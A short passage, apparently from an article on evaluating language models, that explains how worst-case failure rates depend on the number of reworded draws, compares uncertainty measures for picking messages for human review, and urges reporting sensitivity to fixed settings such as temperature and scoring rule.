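The worst case can only be interpreted alongside the number of draws. If each draw has a 1% chance of exposing a serious failure, 5 draws will find at least one about 5% of the time, and 25 draws about 22% of the time. An evaluator who tries fewer rewordings will therefore tend to report a better worst case for the same model.

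The spread for each input helps find messages whose verdict depends on the wording, but it is less reliable for choosing which messages a person should review. Weng and colleagues set aside the 5% of inputs that each of three measures rated most uncertain, and compared the error rates on the rest. Choosing the inputs with mean scores closest to 0.5 worked best in 7 of the 14 combinations, and choosing those with the largest spread worked best in 5.

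Messing recommends reporting separately how much the result depends on choices that stay fixed throughout the test, such as the temperature, the model and the scoring method. If a stricter scoring rule would double the failure rate, readers need both rates.
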